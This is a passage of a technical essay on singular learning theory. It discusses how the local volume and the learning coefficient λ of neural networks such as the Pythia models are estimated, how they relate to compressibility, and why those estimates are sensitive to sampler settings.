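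The average over infinitely many samples would still be correct, but the samples that contribute most to it are so rare that practically every run greatly underestimates the volume. Large overestimates are rare, since the chance of overestimating by m orders of magnitude is at most one in 10^m. When two ways of choosing directions disagree, the larger estimate is therefore almost certainly the better one.

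Importance sampling makes long directions more likely to be drawn, then corrects for the bias. In the ellipsoid, we can multiply each direction's components along the long axes by 10 and its components along the short axes by 0.1. After the correction, every sample gives the exact volume, which is that of a ball of radius 10.

Nobody knows the ideal stretch for a real network, so Scherlis and Belrose approximate it using the running average of each weight's squared gradient, which the Adam optimiser already stores. Weights with small gradients get more stretch. This helped substantially on all three networks they tested. On the smallest, a digit classifier with 4,810 weights, using the full Hessian hardly helped, although it would be ideal for an ellipsoid. They don't have an explanation for this.

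### What the volumes look like

The language model was Pythia 31M, one of a family that EleutherAI released with checkpoints from throughout training. The estimated probability of randomly drawing a model that matches it to within 0.01 nats, measured on 20 texts with 10,926 tokens, is one in 10^360,000,000. The local volume fell quickly at the start of training and then roughly exponentially. The plain and improved estimates ran parallel, so this trend doesn't depend on the correction.

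Scherlis and Belrose interpret the negative logarithm of the probability as the network's information content. Taken literally, the figure for Pythia 31M is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits computers commonly use to store one. Underestimating the volume raises the figure. Trained weights may also lie far outside the usual range of the initial distribution, where the Gaussian gives even a wide region little probability.

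When Scherlis and Belrose varied the tolerance ε, the volume shrank roughly as ε^(d/2), as in a regular model with no redundant weights. They suggest that the divergence may be less degenerate than the training loss, or that the Gaussian cuts off the flat directions. The method itself could also produce this result. For example, if the loss is w₁² and a second weight can vary freely within fixed limits, the true low-loss area shrinks as √ε. But in a random direction, the distance to the edge is √ε divided by the size of the direction's w₁ component, so the estimated area, which is proportional to the square of that distance, shrinks as ε. Only directions almost parallel to the free axis reveal the degeneracy, and random sampling practically never finds them in millions of dimensions.

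The comparison between good and bad generalisation used an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, not a language model. One copy was trained normally on CIFAR-10, and another was "poisoned" by also rewarding it for failing on a separate set of images. The poisoned copy generalised worse and ended with a smaller local volume. The difference in volume also appeared on ordinary training images, where the two copies behaved alike. Until about step 30,000, when it began to overfit, the poisoned copy had learned less and had the larger volume.

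Scherlis and Belrose call their results broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis, but they measured only each region's probability under the initial distribution. Testing the hypothesis also requires the factor by which training has concentrated networks in that region, because the probability that training ends there is the product of the two. They also show that gradient descent samples unevenly even within a simple bowl, because it squeezes networks together faster along steep directions than along shallow ones.

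### Why degenerate solutions tolerate coarser weights

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect λ to the minimum description length principle. Under this principle, the best model is the one that minimises the combined length of the model's description and the data encoded using it.

They prove that there is a code whose message exceeds the shortest possible average length by

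λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

plus a remainder that stays bounded in probability. These are the complexity terms of the free energy. To build the code, the sender and receiver agree on a finite list of distributions, so that every distribution the network can represent is within a divergence of ε from one on the list. The sender names one of them and then encodes the data with it. Distributions that take up more of the weight space get shorter names. A larger ε shortens the name but adds about nε to the encoded data, so the best choice is of order 1/n. At that tolerance the chosen distribution fills about n^(−λ) of the weight space, and its name has length λ log n.

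The theorem assumes independent data from a distribution that the network can represent exactly. It also takes the architecture as given.

A less formal argument applies the same idea to rounding. Suppose one weight w lies between −1 and 1 and its best value is 0. If the excess loss is w², it stays below ε = 1/256 as long as w is within 1/16 of zero. Intervals of this size, 1/8 wide, divide the range into 16 parts, so it takes 4 bits to specify which part contains w. If the excess loss is w⁴, it stays below ε as long as w is within 1/4 of zero. The intervals are then 1/2 wide, so there are only four parts and 2 bits are enough.

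| Excess loss | λ | Bits at tolerance 1/256 | Bits at tolerance 1/4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 4 | 6 |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 2 | 3 |

Every entry equals λ log₂(1/ε). With d weights and a grid spacing of h, each cell of the grid has volume h^d. Setting this equal to the low-loss volume, about ε^λ, gives

bits per weight = (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε).

At the same tolerance, then, a solution with a lower λ should survive coarser rounding.

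However, a cell can have the right volume and still not fit inside the low-loss region. For the loss w₁² with a free second weight, λ is 1/2 and the formula gives 2 bits per weight at a tolerance of 1/256. Rounding w₁ to 2 bits can move it by 1/4, which raises the loss to 1/16, or 16 times the tolerance. The total of 4 bits is right only if all of them go to w₁. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the volume condition is a substitute for checking that the cell fits. The formula describes what a compression method could achieve by taking account of which directions are free, whereas uniform rounding gives every weight the same number of bits.

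### Compressing the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues tested the prediction on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, all trained on the same text in the same order. They used checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000 and left out later ones because the original training runs appeared unstable.

Their main method was quantisation, which rounds every weight to one of a few evenly spaced values. They clipped the weights to a range from −M to M, chose M to minimise the loss, and looked for the coarsest grid that raised the loss by at most 0.5 nats. This tolerance is generous, since it lets the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fall to about 61% of its former value. They chose it because the loss began to climb steeply around there, and other tolerances gave curves of similar shape.

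As the estimated λ rose during training, the models needed finer grids. Over the checkpoints that Urdshals and colleagues included in the fit, a straight line accounted for at least 98% of the variation in the number of grid intervals. Other ways of damaging or compressing the models gave weaker results:

| Method | Result as estimated λ rises |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with M chosen to minimise loss | Models need finer grids; close to linear over selected checkpoints |
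| Rounding, with M set to the largest weight | Models need finer grids; poorer linear fit |
| Replacing weight matrices with low-rank approximations | Models mostly tolerate less compression; flat late in training for the 6.9-billion model |
| Noise in proportion to each weight | Models mostly tolerate less noise |
| Noise of equal size on all weights | No simple pattern |
| Removing attention heads, then retraining | Too irregular to compare with λ |

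Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. Urdshals and colleagues suspect that changes in the size of the weights during training obscure the pattern for noise of equal size. Rounding failed altogether at step 90,000 in two of the small models, and they excluded those checkpoints.

The close linear fit for rounding is weaker evidence for the formula than it appears. The fit excludes the points outside the straight stretch. It also uses the number of intervals, whereas the formula predicts that the number of bits, the logarithm of the number of intervals, rises linearly with λ. A line and an exponential curve can look alike over a short range, so the result is better evidence that the number of intervals rises with λ than that the formula is correct.

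Training time is a larger problem, because the estimated λ and the required number of intervals both rise as training goes on, and their curves against the training step look much alike. Any other quantity that grew steadily during training would correlate with compressibility too. A stronger test would compare models at the same training step and similar loss but with different values of λ.

The estimates are also implausibly small, in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights. At a tolerance of 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula implies that a few hundred bits could describe a whole language model. The formula omits the constant in the low-loss volume, and that constant could be enormous at such a coarse tolerance. Urdshals and colleagues call the values unrealistic and treat the experiments as a check on trends in λ.

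### How the settings change the count

The sampler's settings help explain the low values. In the quadratic approximation, a direction adds half a parameter to the count when its curvature equals κ/(nβ). Urdshals and colleagues used κ = 300 and nβ = 30, so this curvature is 10 if we ignore their sampler's adaptive step sizes. If nearly all curvatures are far below 10, the estimate of λ is close to 0.05 times their sum. A rise in the estimate could then mean that the loss has become sharper in the same directions, without the model using more weights.

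The random-direction method errs in the opposite direction. For Pythia 31M, the volumes it estimates shrink with an exponent of about 15 million, more than ten thousand times the sampler's estimates for λ. The two methods measure different losses and limit the weights differently, but the gap is so wide that neither number can be used as the model's effective parameter count.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied how the sampler behaves in Pythia-1B. They measured the model's 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 MLP blocks) on the task of choosing the right closing bracket. Under standard settings, the sampler moved weights by several times their typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they strengthened the pull toward the trained weights enough to prevent this, the estimate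 reflected only the pull and not the loss. They did not study whole-model estimates on ordinary text, so this problem may affect the results of Urdshals and colleagues less, or differently.

Ji and colleagues instead made random changes small enough to preserve the predictions. Within that range, the loss was almost perfectly quadratic, so they could calculate the effective parameter count from the curvatures for any ratio nβ/κ. The count never levelled off, and it grew about 16-fold as the ratio rose from 10⁴ to 10⁶, in units where each weight's typical size is 1. No gap in the curvatures separates the directions that matter from the rest, so the count depends on the chosen cutoff.

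Their study also shows how a trend across the whole model can produce a convincing correlation. They compared changes in each component's total curvature with changes in how much removing that component worsened the predictions. The median correlation was 0.51 after they controlled for loss, weight size and training step, and it was still 0.50 when they replaced each component's own effect with the median effect across components. Most of the correlation therefore came from changes that the components shared. At the end of training, components with a higher estimated λ tended to matter more for the bracket task, with a rank correlation of 0.64, but the correlation was only 0.16 for brackets in natural text.

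Comparisons are safest between checkpoints of one model measured with the same settings. Even these assume that the settings affect every checkpoint alike, which Urdshals and colleagues state as a hypothesis. Comparing models of different sizes is riskier because the settings differed. Urdshals and colleagues used a step size of 0.001 for the smallest Pythia model and 0.000003 for the largest, and ran the sampler for half as many steps on the large models. Without the adaptive step sizes, the sampler would typically move a weight in a flat direction by about 0.06 in the smallest model and 0.02 in the largest. They also note that changing β changes the estimate even for a single model, although any value of β is valid in principle.

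Sampling near a checkpoint can still lead to predictions that researchers can test by other means. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 15 million weights to generate grids of filled and empty sites in which a connected path runs from bottom to top. They used a local sampler to measure how the loss responds when the share of filled sites changes. The results suggested that the network would learn about connected paths more easily from sparser grids, and it did learn faster when they retrained it with more sparse grids. Their measure is a covariance, not λ, and the evidence for it comes from the retraining. Levine mentions that researchers have used related estimators to identify tens of thousands of candidate structures in a billion-parameter language model, but describes the validation of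 work on jumps in λ as preliminary.

### Complexity rises as a model learns

In most of the Pythia models, the estimated λ rose smoothly during training, and in Pythia 31M the local volume fell. A better language model has learned more regularities from its text, and storing them takes more precisely set weights. An early checkpoint is easier to compress mainly because it has learned less that compression could damage.

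The free energy formula shows how little a Bayesian learner's loss would have to fall to justify the extra complexity. Suppose there are 100 million training texts of 2,048 tokens, each text counted as one data point, so that log n is about 18.4. A rise of 100 in λ then adds about 1,840 to the free energy, which a loss reduction of 0.00002 nats per text would offset. Even a rise of 15 million would require a reduction of only about 0.0014 nats per token. The two methods give vastly different estimates of λ, but with either estimate, a small gain in prediction outweighs the added complexity.

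A low λ or a large local volume is therefore evidence of a better solution only when the training losses are similar. In the poisoned image classifier, for example, the larger volume early in training reflected poor learning, and the smaller volume at the end reflected overfitting.

These measures also cover only part of what people want from a language model. Urdshals and colleagues point out that much of a model's capacity goes into memorised text, which many abilities may not need, so a limit on how far the whole model can be compressed could be too strict when only one ability has to be preserved. Their theory treats stretches of text as independent data points and concerns the loss on pretraining text. It does not yet explain the abilities that models gain from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.
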